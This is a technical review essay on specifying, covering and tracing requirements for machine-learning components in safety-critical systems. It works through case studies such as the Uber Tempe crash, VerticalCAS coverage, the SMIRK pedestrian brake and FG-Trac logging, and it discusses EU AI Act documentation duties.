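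Their example of an irrelevant attribute also shows how uncertain such judgements are. They suggest that road surface quality affects lane detection while ambient temperature may not, but a paper published three months earlier by several of the same researchers lists extreme temperature among the factors that can degrade a camera's images.

### Combining camera faults

That earlier paper, *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, applies situation coverage, which measures how many of the possible situations around a system its engineers have considered. The York researchers use it to find the conditions that go into the fixed form of requirement described above.

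One analysis begins with an existing list of 30 factors that affect car cameras and excludes any that change only the frame rate or cause dropped frames. The final table has 22 factors of five types: manufacturing differences, ageing, use, environment and interaction with the rest of the vehicle. Experts divide each factor into two or three states. A lens scratch, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. The experts also record which factors depend on each other, so that engineers can remove impossible combinations.

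The five types give grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations, or 252 in total. The total is manageable because each grid combines factors only within one type. Scratches belong to "use" and low light to "environment", so no grid contains a scratched lens at night, when headlights would make the scratch matter most. Combining all five grids would give about 80.6 million situations. The final stage is supposed to cover the full range of operating conditions, but the researchers leave it to future work to decide which situations to prioritise.

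Removing impossible combinations helps very little here, because it shrinks only the grid for "use", from 144 situations to 108. The table lists three dependencies within that grid, including one between scratches and obstructions, and applying all three strictly would leave 70 situations. The published grid still contains a scratched lens with no obstruction, so a reader can't tell which rule removed the 36 situations. The grids come from a position paper with no experiment, and its expert judgements are only illustrations.

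### Filling the cells for collision avoidance

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* describes a method of reducing the number of cells. Engineers first combine similar attributes where possible, such as the type and intensity of rain. They then identify which remaining attributes depend on each other, remove combinations that are impossible or harmless, and divide each attribute into ranges. A program checks which cells the existing simulations have visited and lists the rest, so that engineers can run new simulations for them. The researchers tested the method on VerticalCAS, a vertical collision-avoidance system with five input variables, using 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations.

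| Domain | Cells | Cells visited |
|---|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 | Not reported |
| Without the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical rate | 192,000 | 6,455 (3.36%) |
| Without states classed as unreachable or harmless | 76,416 | 2,001 (2.62%) |

Coverage fell in the last step because that step removed most of the visited cells. Low coverage is not surprising, since nobody had designed the simulations to fill the cells. The list of gaps is more useful than the percentage because simulation engineers can place two aircraft in almost any position and so fill the gaps one by one. They could not do the same with photographs of pedestrians. The method also does not yet handle attributes without a natural order, such as the type of road user.

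Dropping two variables accounts for nearly all of the reduction. The researchers dropped the other aircraft's vertical rate because that aircraft flew level in every simulation, although aircraft in service also climb and descend. They dropped the previous advice because it does not describe the positions of the aircraft. But in the related system ACAS Xu, the previous advice helps determine which network is used. If VerticalCAS works the same way, whole networks could go untested. Across all five variables, the simulations visited at most about 0.1% of the cells.

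The first filter is sound. It removes states in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to come within 100 feet of each other's altitude in the time left, assuming a maximum vertical rate of 3,200 feet per minute. With ten seconds left, the limit is 633 feet. The second filter removes states in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, on the grounds that these are not critical, but that is true only if the network gives sensible advice. Suppose a pilot is 200 feet below the other aircraft, descending slowly, with 20 seconds left. If the network wrongly advises a climb, it could cause a collision. The second filter removes this state, although the first keeps it, so the paper is wrong to claim that the reduction preserves all safety-relevant combinations.

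A cell also counts as covered after a single visit, whatever advice the network gave. The researchers acknowledge this and treat coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

Data can fill most of the ranges and still have unrealistic proportions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, examined this with data from the same simulation experiments. For each attribute, they compared the data with a target distribution using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

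D = Σ P ln(P/Q)

P is the target share of each range, Q is the share in the data, and the divergence D is zero when they match. Under the proposed threshold, a value of 0.5 or more counts as a failure. The data covered 89.65% of the ranges for altitude difference, but the divergence was 1.04 because most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero and the target was much more spread out.

A second measure, Cramér's V, is 0.17 for the same attribute, which the paper rates as "good". By the paper's formula, a V of 0.17 means that moving less than 9% of the data would reproduce the target. The data is much more concentrated than the target, so this can't be right, and the calculation probably contains an error.

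The failure may not matter much either, because the target came from expert assumptions rather than recorded flights, and engineers may well want more data on small altitude differences, where collisions happen. Stefani and colleagues also set the domain's limit at 2,800 feet, while the coverage paper set it at 1,500 feet. Both papers describe their numbers as demonstrations, but a coverage percentage means little until engineers have justified the domain's limits.

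### Linking each image to a scenario

Engineers can measure coverage only if they know which operating conditions each piece of data represents. Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (2026) proposes a formal link, in both directions, between the data and the operational design domain (ODD). It represents the ODD as a set of scenarios. Each scenario includes the possible positions, speeds and paths of the vehicle and of other road users or aircraft, along with a description of the environment. Logical rules exclude implausible scenarios, such as a car crossing a motorway. A "support function" then maps each scenario to the data points that show it.

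With this mapping, engineers can check whether every scenario has data, whether it has enough, and whether the data represent the ODD without bias. They first describe the ODD in ordinary language, identify its dimensions, and write the formal scenarios. They then compare the scenarios with the data set and delete unneeded data or collect what is missing.

Tracing images back to scenarios could also show that the ODD is incomplete. If an image recorded on the intended route matches no scenario, either the image is irrelevant or the engineers left something out of the ODD. Rabe's last step keeps only the data needed to represent the formal ODD, so it could delete the evidence of the omission. Engineers should review unmatched images before deleting any.

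The proposal is part of a doctoral project. According to its abstract, the process can substantially reduce the amount of data "while preserving performance", but the paper reports no results showing this and lists tests on three public driving data sets as future work.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber had restricted testing in the area to mapped routes, speeds of up to 45 mph and roads other than highways. It excluded heavy rain, snow and snow-covered roads, but allowed driving in any light. The car was on a mapped route at about 44 mph, on a dry road with street lighting, so it was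 within all these restrictions.

The restrictions did not cover how pedestrians behave, and the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned each object it classified a likely goal, such as following a lane. It did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from a person's movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

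The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second, as designed, to guard against false alarms and let the operator take over. The operator had been looking down towards a phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

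The missing condition was only one of several failures. The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

Uber already knew that people sometimes crossed the road away from crosswalks, but its design omitted this condition. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing this way, and it trained them to prepare for it. A reviewer could have found the omission by comparing the software's assumptions with the training course. The omission remained after all that driving because nobody had turned the operators' experience into a requirement on the software.

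After the crash, Uber added jaywalking as a possible goal and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran revised software on the sensor data from the crash. The software correctly classified the woman at about 88 metres and would have begun to brake more than four seconds before the time of impact. Uber had made many changes by then, so the result does not show how much adding the jaywalking goal contributed.

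### How far revision can help

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) raise a more basic objection and cite the Tempe crash in support. They argue that people describe a domain by features they notice, such as fog or road layout, while a neural network processes arrays of numbers, so the conditions in which the network works may not match any boundary a person would think to write down. In their example, an object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus. They argue that refining the ODD will at best "plug a few more holes" and may create false confidence. They would instead examine the trained model to find out where it works, then design protection for the conditions where it doesn't. They admit they don't know how feasible this is, and each retraining could change where the model works.

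The Uber crash partly supports the case for describing operating conditions more completely. If the operational design domain had included jaywalkers, the developers would have known that the software had to predict such crossings, but that alone would not have made it recognise a woman with a bicycle.

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) treats the description of the operating domain as a document that engineers keep revising. They write a grammar, which is a set of rules for combining conditions into scenarios, and use the failures they find to refine both the requirements and the assumptions. The paper does not claim that this finds every failure. It also separates valid failures from "spurious" ones, which arise in scenarios outside the intended domain. This distinction is risky if the domain is described incorrectly. If engineers had assumed that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks,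 they could have dismissed a simulated version of the Tempe crash as spurious. Engineers should therefore check whether a scenario can occur on the real route before they discard the failure.

Uber could have added jaywalkers to its list simply by revising it, because people had already seen them and had a word for them. Engineers can also estimate how many such conditions they have yet to meet. Suppose 20 conditions each appeared in only one of 10,000 test drives (invented numbers). A standard estimate from Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives the next drive about a 0.2% chance of meeting a new condition. That may be tolerable for a few test cars with attentive operators, but a fleet that makes 10,000 drives a day could meet as many as 20 new conditions on its first day. The estimate also counts only conditions that somebody recognises as new, so it leaves out the ones that worry Ryan and McDermid,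 which look ordinary to a person but make the model fail.

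## What a trace link shows once a model has been trained

Engineers can write down a condition the model must handle, such as pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, but nobody can point to the weights that handle it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* treats this as a doubt that a safety case has to answer. Tracing a requirement to training data, learning settings and test cases lets engineers show that the model handles particular examples, but not that it handles every case the requirement covers. The paper suggests tracing more tests to each requirement, or rewriting the requirement to specify which cases the model can and can't detect. The rewritten requirement is easier to support but may restrict where people can use the system.

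Developers have the same problem when they look for faults. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, seven of 19 participants brought up traceability. They said that when a perception system misses a performance target, the mixture of trained models and conventional code makes the cause hard to find. They also wanted trace links to cover models, data sets and driving scenarios, as well as requirements and code.

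### One requirement and its three links

Three kinds of link survive training: those between requirements, those from a model file to the data and code that produced it, and those from requirements to test results. For example, a hypothetical requirement for the emergency braking function, ML-12, might require the model to detect a pedestrian within five camera frames of the moment the pedestrian is 25 metres away, in at least 99% of encounters in daylight rain.

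| Link | What the record connects | What else it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement to requirement | The hazard (the car hits a pedestrian because it brakes too late), the safety goal (at up to 40 km/h, stop before reaching a pedestrian in the car's path) and ML-12 | Why ML-12 is enough for the safety goal, the assumptions behind this, and who approved it |
| Artefact to artefact | Model file 4.2, data set 17, labelling rules 6, the training code and the converted file in the car | Training settings, random seed, software and hardware versions, and a fingerprint of each file (a short code computed from its contents) |
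| Requirement to evidence | ML-12, the test procedure, test set 9 and the result: 300 encounters, no late detections | The fingerprint of the tested file, the date, the tester, and why 300 encounters are enough |

The reason in the first row is a calculation of stopping distance. At 40 km/h and ten frames per second, the car travels 5.6 metres during five frames and another 5.6 metres in the half second before the brakes take effect. It then needs 12.3 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road. The total is 23.5 metres, which is within the 25 metres. The 99% needs a separate reason, such as a radar that detects people the camera model misses. The reason for the test is that a model that was late in 1% of encounters would have only about a 5% chance of completing 300 encounters without a late detection.

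The records also have to refer to the same file. If the team tested model 4.1 but installed 4.2, every entry can be accurate and still give no evidence about the model in the car. Comparing the files' fingerprints would reveal the mismatch. An auditor can trace ML-12 to a file of weights and to a test of that file, but the records don't link the requirement to anything inside the file.

### Data and design decisions in place of detailed requirements

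In *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) looked for substitutes for trace links by asking what the links are for. In ordinary software, a link is often just a comment with a requirement number above a piece of code. Although the link proves nothing, writing it makes an engineer think about why the code is there, and a missing link can reveal an unwanted function or a forgotten requirement.

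Under the aviation standard DO-178C, engineers refine software requirements until a programmer can write the code from them "without further information". Aravantinos and Diehl argue that these low-level requirements can't exist for most jobs that need a neural network, because engineers who could divide the task that finely could also program it. They replace the low-level requirements with the training data set, the network architecture and the learning configuration, which are everything the training software needs to produce the model. The configuration includes the loss function, the random seeds, and the software and hardware versions, so that the three together determine one particular network.

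The hard part is then linking the data to the requirement above. If the requirement is to recognise obstacles in urban areas, every image is urban, so linking them all to the requirement doesn't justify any particular image. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore add a "domain coverage model", which divides the domain into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and link each image to its part, much as Rabe later links data to scenarios. If a part has too many images, the division is too coarse, and if it has too few, the division is too fine, but they don't say how many is too many or too few. They also allow engineers to write the domain coverage model after collecting the data, because the right level of detail depends on what the data contain. This is practical but risky, because engineers who start from a data set without roundabouts may leave them out of the model too, and nobody will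 notice the gap.

Links between images and parts of the domain still serve some of the purposes of tracing. A part of the domain with no images points to a forgotten condition, and an image that fits no part may not belong in the data set. But tracing can no longer find an unintended function. In the system that told bears from dogs by the snow in the background, every bear image could have been correctly linked to a part called "bears in winter" while the network learned to detect snow. In conventional code, a rule about snow would be a few lines that trace to no requirement. Tracing can also miss a forgotten requirement, because having images of roundabouts doesn't guarantee that the network learned anything about them.

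In theory, the training software could link each weight to the images that influenced it most. Aravantinos and Diehl reject this because nobody can interpret the role of a single neuron, so the links would mean nothing to a reviewer. They propose tracing the developers' decisions instead. Developers repeatedly test and change a network, so each new version should link to the version it replaced and to the scores that show an improvement. The scoring should suit the function; for example, it might tolerate mistaking a car for a pedestrian but not the reverse. However, this approach gives up a benefit of conventional tracing, which lets a reviewer check the finished product regardless of how it was developed.

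An improved score is also a weak justification. On 1,000 test images, an error rate of 2% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so a small improvement may be due to chance. The overall score can rise while the model gets worse at detecting wheelchair users, and a model can be better than its predecessor without being good enough. Aravantinos and Diehl acknowledge that developers could cheat by presenting the last of many attempts as their first. They consider making developers start from a catalogue of simple networks and add one layer at a time, but some networks improve only after several layers have been added. Suppliers may also object that the version history would reveal trade secrets.

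The safety conference SAFECOMP rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl published the anonymous reviews with it. One reviewer praised the links between versions but objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that a trained network will meet its requirements. That is true, but a conventional trace link doesn't provide this confidence either. A comment with a requirement number only shows which code to read. The confidence comes from reading that code, and a code reviewer can't read a network's weights in the same way.

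### Recording the reason for a link

The links between requirements matter more once a model has been trained, because people can still check them. The textbook chapter *Advanced Traceability* describes a defence contractor that prepared for an audit by laying out the requirements along one side of an office floor and the code along the other, with string taped between them. A more common method is a matrix, with one set of requirements on each axis and a mark wherever two are related. Matrices are mostly empty and hard to follow across several levels. More seriously, a mark records that two requirements are related, but not why the lower-level requirements are enough to satisfy the higher-level one.

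A satisfaction argument supplies that reason. In one of the chapter's examples, a driver must be able to take a military vehicle over soft, wet mud. This leads to four system requirements: the vehicle must have three axles, drive all its wheels, have at least 25 centimetres of ground clearance and weigh at most 1.5 tonnes. A matrix would show four marks. The satisfaction argument adds that all four requirements are necessary and that the mud can support 0.5 tonnes per axle, which explains the weight limit. A reader can also see that the argument omits two assumptions it depends on, that the axles share the weight equally and that the 1.5 tonnes includes the crew and cargo.

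The strength of the mud is a fact about the world, and no requirement on the vehicle can change it. *From Failure to Alignment* gives the general form of such arguments, which comes from the researchers Zave and Jackson:

D, S ⊨ R

The specification S satisfies the requirement R only if the domain assumptions D are true. *Advanced Traceability* gives the example of the New York underground, where the signalling software relied on an assumption about trains' stopping distance. The assumption was correct at first, but trains became heavier and took longer to stop, which led to a series of accidents in the 1970s even though the software had not changed. For a learned component, D also includes assumptions about the training data, such as that rain in the images looks like rain on the road. In the record for ML-12, D includes the braking rate. If worn tyres reduce it from 5 to 4 metres per second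 squared, the car needs 26.5 metres to stop and can hit the pedestrian even if the model meets ML-12.

A written argument can also be wrong. Another example in the chapter is a cooker that must boil ten litres of water in four minutes. According to the satisfaction argument, either a 3-kilowatt electric plate or a gas ring with enough gas pressure can do this. Because the argument uses "and" and "or", logical rules can turn it into a list of the five combinations of parts that would work. But in four minutes a 3-kilowatt plate can warm ten litres by only about 17°C. Logical analysis can't catch this error, but an engineer can, because the claim that the plate alone is enough is written in the argument. A matrix would not have included that claim.

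In *Metamodel-Based Multi-View Modeling Framework for Machine Learning Systems*, Husen, Washizaki and colleagues present M3S, a framework intended to keep a set of models consistent. It covers everything from business goals to model training, and a metamodel, which defines how elements of the different models relate, guides the analysis. Shahbeigi and Hawkins reviewed a 2022 version that combined six modelling techniques, including goal models, STPA and a safety case, and used a matrix to show which elements were related. They criticise it for not discussing the reasons for these relationships. An engineer could see from the matrix that an unsafe control action and a safety-case goal were related, but not whether achieving the goal would prevent the action.

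The framework now classifies each relationship, for example as "aggregate" or "contribution", and when a trained model misses a performance target, a tool marks the higher-level goals this affects. This helps engineers see the consequences of a failure, but the "contribution" label doesn't specify how much contribution is enough. In a trial with a traffic-sign classifier, none of three trained models met every performance requirement, and neither did two repaired versions of the best one. The developers then judged some test images too extreme for the intended driving conditions and suggested leaving out the worst. The links cannot show whether that is acceptable. Excluding the images requires an argument that such images won't occur within the ODD.

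In the York lane-centring study, Shahbeigi and colleagues provide a table in which the links from the perception requirements to the model's thresholds point to justifications in the text. The table has no column for the step from the car's requirement to the perception requirements. The link to the accuracy threshold of 0.889 points to a label, J1, that does not appear in the section it names. A reviewer who followed the link would notice the missing label and find the unquantified mitigations behind the threshold, whereas a matrix would have only a mark in that cell.

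### Which data produced the model

A provenance record covers the links between artefacts. Tools such as MLflow record the settings and versions used in each training run, which helps a team reproduce a model. The team can also use the record to find which models were trained on faulty data, for example after discovering that a labeller ignored people on scooters for a week.

The owner of an ordinary log can edit it, perhaps after an accident. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) addresses this weakness with FG-Trac, a tool that records whether each sample was used for training or testing, when each training event took place and which version of the model was involved.

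FG-Trac protects these logs with a hash function (H), which turns any text into a short code. Changing a single character of the text produces a completely different code. The tool hashes every log entry, then hashes the codes in pairs, and continues until one code is left, called the Merkle root. For four entries with codes a, b, c and d:

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

FG-Trac publishes the root on a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can rewrite without leaving a trace, and keeps the entries private. To check the third entry, an auditor needs that entry, the code d and the combined code H(a, b). The auditor recalculates the root from these and compares it with the published one. If anyone has edited the entry since publication, the two won't match. With a million entries, the auditor needs only about 20 codes.

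Chen and colleagues measured the cost on one set of small photographs and two sets of brain scans.

| Data | Time per pass through the data, without FG-Trac | With FG-Trac | Size of the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 photographs | 9.31 s | 9.47 s | 1.2 GB |
| Scans of 871 people (autism) | 0.53 s | 1.31 s | 1.1 GB |
| Scans of 582 people (ADHD) | 0.28 s | 0.83 s | 0.5 GB |

Accuracy and prediction time barely changed. The brain-scan model took two to three times as long to train, though each pass still took about a second. The logs grow in proportion to the number of samples and passes, so a million photographs would produce about 20 gigabytes over the same 100 passes. Storage is therefore unlikely to be an obstacle for a carmaker.

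FG-Trac can also estimate how a training sample j affected the model's answer for another sample i:

influence of j on i = Σ ∇ℓ(θ, i) · ∇ℓ(θ, j), summed over saved versions of the model

Here θ is the set of weights in a saved version, ℓ is the loss on a sample, and ∇ℓ is the direction in weight space that increases this loss fastest. If the directions for i and j are similar, training on j also reduces the error on i, and the score is positive. For one randomly chosen photograph of a deer, other deer photographs had the highest scores, about 9 to 12, while photographs of frogs, cats and horses scored about −1.6. These scores take the most computation of any part of the method, because the work grows with the number of saved versions, samples and weights. They could help a developer investigate a failed test by identifying training images that pushed the model towards the wrong answer, some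 of which may be mislabelled.

The Merkle root shows that nobody has changed the logs since publication, but not that they were originally complete or true. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FG-Trac does not deal with operators who bypass or suppress logging before that point. For example, a supplier who trains ten networks and delivers the one that scores best by chance could run the other nine without FG-Trac. To prevent this, a customer would need control over the training computers, and Chen and colleagues suggest secure hardware as a future solution. FG-Trac identifies a sample by a hash of the user's or subject's identifier, and the paper describes no hash of the image or its label. If someone replaced an image after the safety review but kept its identifier, the logs would still pass the check.

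Even perfect logs would not show that the model meets ML-12, because it could train on thousands of images of pedestrians in rain and still detect people too late. High influence scores would not show it either, because training on those images can reduce the error without reducing it enough. A model trained without any images of rain might also pass the ML-12 test. Engineers therefore still have to test the model, and the provenance record helps them explain the result and establish which model it belongs to.

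### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep several of these records, but the duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and amended the Act. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the later date applies only to products regulated by the laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I.

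| Type of high-risk system | Examples | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | Systems used in employment or education | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product under Annex I, Section A | Medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Part of a product under Annex I, Section B | Cars, aircraft, machinery | Mostly not directly; through the law for each sector |

Most of the examples in this field are therefore outside the Act's direct reach. Under the Omnibus, the sector laws for Section B products are expected to adopt matching requirements "in due course", including those on documentation and logging. Machinery has only just moved to Section B. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, requires the European Commission to add the high-risk requirements and the Act's provision on keeping logs to the machinery rules. The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. The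 provider must intend the component to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so software meant only for convenience or user assistance does not count.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes to the Act's text. Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV requires it to cover the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the training data came from and how they were labelled, the test methods, and signed and dated test reports, among other things. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Smaller companies have simpler documentation duties, and the Omnibus extended these to somewhat larger firms (Future of Life Institute, *AI Act Documents*).

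Article 12 requires that the system can automatically log events throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. A record of training does not meet this requirement. FG-Trac, for example, wrote no logs when the model made predictions in the brain-scan experiments. Providers and the organisations that use the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it.

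These rules cover the links between artefacts and the test evidence in some detail, but are less specific about the links between requirements. Annex IV calls for a description of why the performance metrics are appropriate, which comes closest to a satisfaction argument. A provider could use it to explain why mean average precision suits a tumour detector without explaining why a score of 0.90 is enough. Article 9 gives an authority some grounds to ask for that explanation, because it requires providers to test against thresholds they defined beforehand, which must be appropriate to the system's intended purpose.

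## How far requirements can be fixed before training

A company could meet the AI Act's duty to define thresholds beforehand by writing them down the day before the final test, when its developers already know roughly how well the model performs. AMLAS calls for thresholds to be set before training, but the best-documented project to use it only partly followed this order. Practitioners in several studies say it is hard to specify a model or its data that early.

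### An emergency brake in a simulator

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that Swedish companies and research institutes built for a driving simulator. The researchers believe their work is the first complete use of AMLAS by people who did not write the method. SMIRK works only on rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

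A radar reports any object that the car would hit within four seconds, and a neural network (YOLOv5) checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a "safety cage" checks the result, mainly with an anomaly detector. This second network compresses the image, rebuilds it and measures the difference, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar objects. The cage also applies a few common-sense rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground. The car brakes only if the object passes these checks.

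The system safety requirement is that SMIRK start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A hazard workshop identified two ways to violate it, which were missing a pedestrian and braking for something else. A driver can do little to counteract the second, called "ghost braking". The team turned these hazards into two ML safety requirements. The component must identify pedestrians in every valid scenario when the radar gives its warning, and it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data.

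The team built prototypes before writing the requirements, then developed the system in cycles. Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the requirements only once a working version existed. Borg and colleagues found that early prototyping sped up the safety work. It also meant the team knew a good deal about what the network could do before approving the numbers in the requirements.

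| Requirement on the component | Origin of the number | Result on the verification data |
|---|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy | An example in AMLAS, checked in a feasibility study | 94.4% |
| Miss at most 7% within 50 m | Earlier research on safety cages | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | Earlier research on safety cages | 0.015% |
| In 99% of five-frame sequences, miss a pedestrian in at most one frame | Adapted from the Bosch and York crossing study | 97.7% |
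| Locate pedestrians to within 50 cm | The same crossing study | Largest error 12.8 cm |
| Process 10 images per second | Faster reactions would hardly shorten the braking distance | Slowest image took 52 milliseconds |

None of these numbers is derived from a limit on how often the car may hit somebody. One of them, "accuracy", was also unclear until the test, when it turned out to mean the number of correct detections divided by the number of all images, including those without a pedestrian. Even a perfect detector would therefore have scored only about 96%.

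The fourth result fails the requirement as written, which allows at most 1% of sequences to contain two or more misses. In the test, 2.3% did. The test report records a pass because it uses a limit of 3%. The looser limit may be a clerical error, but Borg and colleagues don't explain it.

### The road worker

The team generated its data from eight human figures in the simulator's catalogue. Each appears in 616 scenarios that vary the person's speed, direction and distance. Another 100 scenarios show spheres, cubes and other shapes that the car must not brake for. The team improved on the crossing study by replacing the word "sufficient" in the data requirements with checkable ranges, such as all distances from 10 to 100 metres.

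The list of pedestrians the car must handle also came from the catalogue. The list contains no girls or female road workers, so the requirements do not cover them. The available data determined the requirement, which reverses the order in AMLAS.

The team kept three figures (a businesswoman, a boy and a male road worker) out of development. Engineers who had not worked on the model used them for the verification tests. The table gives the test results at all distances.

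| Group | Images | Missed by the network alone | Missed with the safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Road worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Boy | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
| Anyone at the edge of the picture | 1,031 | 165 (16%) | 226 (22%) |

Nearly all the component's failures to detect the boy occurred beyond 80 metres, where the requirements do not apply. Within 80 metres, it missed him in only 0.6% of images. Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome group, show that the limits hold even for them, and conclude that the component meets all its requirements.

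They did no such analysis for the road worker, whom the component missed most often. Within 50 metres, the component missed a pedestrian in 2,927 images. The boy accounts for 249 of these and the businesswoman for at most 87, which leaves about 2,600 for the road worker. Each pedestrian appears in roughly 29,000 images at that range, so the component missed the road worker about 9% of the time. This exceeds the 7% limit, which the component meets only when the results for all three pedestrians are averaged.

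The network recognised the pedestrian almost perfectly, but the anomaly detector then rejected him, probably because his clothes differed from those of the three people in the training data. After rejecting an object, the cage ignores it for the rest of the encounter, so one mistaken rejection can leave a person undetected until the car hits him. During the inspection, reviewers had added a requirement to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, which conflicts with the requirement to reject anything that does not resemble the training data. A reviewer could have noticed this conflict by reading the requirements, although nobody could have predicted the 9% before training.

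The network alone produced false positives in 0.21% of images, twice the limit, and the team met the limit by adding the cage instead of relaxing the requirement. At short distances, the anomaly detector could not reliably tell cylinders from people. The team switched it off within 10 metres, a less satisfactory change because the requirement to reject unfamiliar objects contains no such exception.

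Tests of the whole system revealed none of this. In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, four of them with the road worker, the car always began braking at the first opportunity. It still hit the pedestrian twice, once at almost its full speed of 58 km/h, because the person started only 20 metres away and ran towards it. SMIRK passed anyway, since its requirement covers when the car starts to brake and not whether it stops in time.

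### What practitioners report

SMIRK's difficulties are familiar in industry. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) identified 17 underlying challenges from interviews with ten people, most of them from five companies in fields such as cars and telecommunications. Six interviewees said that requirements had become disconnected from data selection because nobody had defined how varied or complete the data should be. One asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Five said that the safety standards their companies use give no suitable guidance for developing ML models.

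Two of the challenges closely match what happened in SMIRK. The design domain can depend on which data are available, as SMIRK's depended on the simulator's catalogue. One interviewee reported that a monitor giving a "second opinion" on a model's detections lowers the share of real objects it lets through, as happened with the road worker.

The four data scientists interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* worked in research, finance and the car industry. One insisted that a project needs clear requirements to succeed, above all a specified evaluation measure, but added that customers do not understand these measures. The study also cites an earlier survey in which developers considered it impossible to estimate in advance what accuracy they could achieve. These views are compatible, because a team can choose the measure early and still not know what value is realistic.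 The same data scientist described a similar problem with data protection law, which requires a company to say in advance which personal data it needs. A model might need 20 out of 100 attributes, but the company can't know which 20 until it trains the model.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite research on car perception by Habibullah and colleagues (2024), who found that engineers struggle to decide how much detail an operational design domain (ODD) should contain. Cars now also need functions that detect when they enter or leave an ODD, and a vague ODD makes the requirements for those functions vague too.

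Broader surveys suggest that many teams write few requirements of this kind. In *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023), an international survey, respondents most commonly documented requirements in interactive notebooks, files in which data scientists usually keep code next to its results. Project leaders and data scientists did most of the requirements work, and aligning requirements with data was among the main challenges.

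In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) surveyed 22 practitioners in August and September 2025 about which properties they test or should test. Of the 128 answers, about 19% concerned the quality of predictions, mainly accuracy. Speed of response and bias each accounted for about 6%, and most other properties came up only once or twice.

The studies are small or cover machine learning in general, and they record what people say about their work. They show that early requirements are probably often vague, but they do not measure whether projects that fix requirements early produce safer components.

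### Revising requirements after failures

*From Failure to Alignment* treats both requirements and the operating domain as things that engineers keep revising. In its framework, REAL, engineers group failures by cause, then choose whether to repair the system, rewrite the requirement or restate the conditions in which it applies. They then test again. According to the paper, this cycle may never settle, because one repair can cause a new failure.

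The researchers tried REAL on a simulated emergency brake with a version of YOLOv5 trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs. The YOLOv5 model consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger network | Mean average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but late braking at short range persisted |
| Retraining on 1,000 examples of children | In scenarios that had always ended in a collision, none did in normal weather; in fog, successful braking rose from 0% to 100% |
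| Retraining on 50 examples of failures | Almost no improvement |
| Partial braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

The researchers added limits on visibility, processing time and confidence to the requirements only after this, along with a weaker guarantee for cases where the detector is unsure. Adding the weaker guarantee late is defensible, because nobody needs a rule for partial confidence until the detector turns out to produce it. But partial braking at 30% confidence could cause more needless stops, and the paper gives no figure for them.

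The success rates are also weak evidence of general safety. The tests reused scenarios in which the model had failed before retraining, so they show that the repair worked on known failures. The original fog experiment had five runs for each type of pedestrian. If the repeat had the same number, five successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%. The paper acknowledges that no practitioners took part and that it did not compare REAL with another method.

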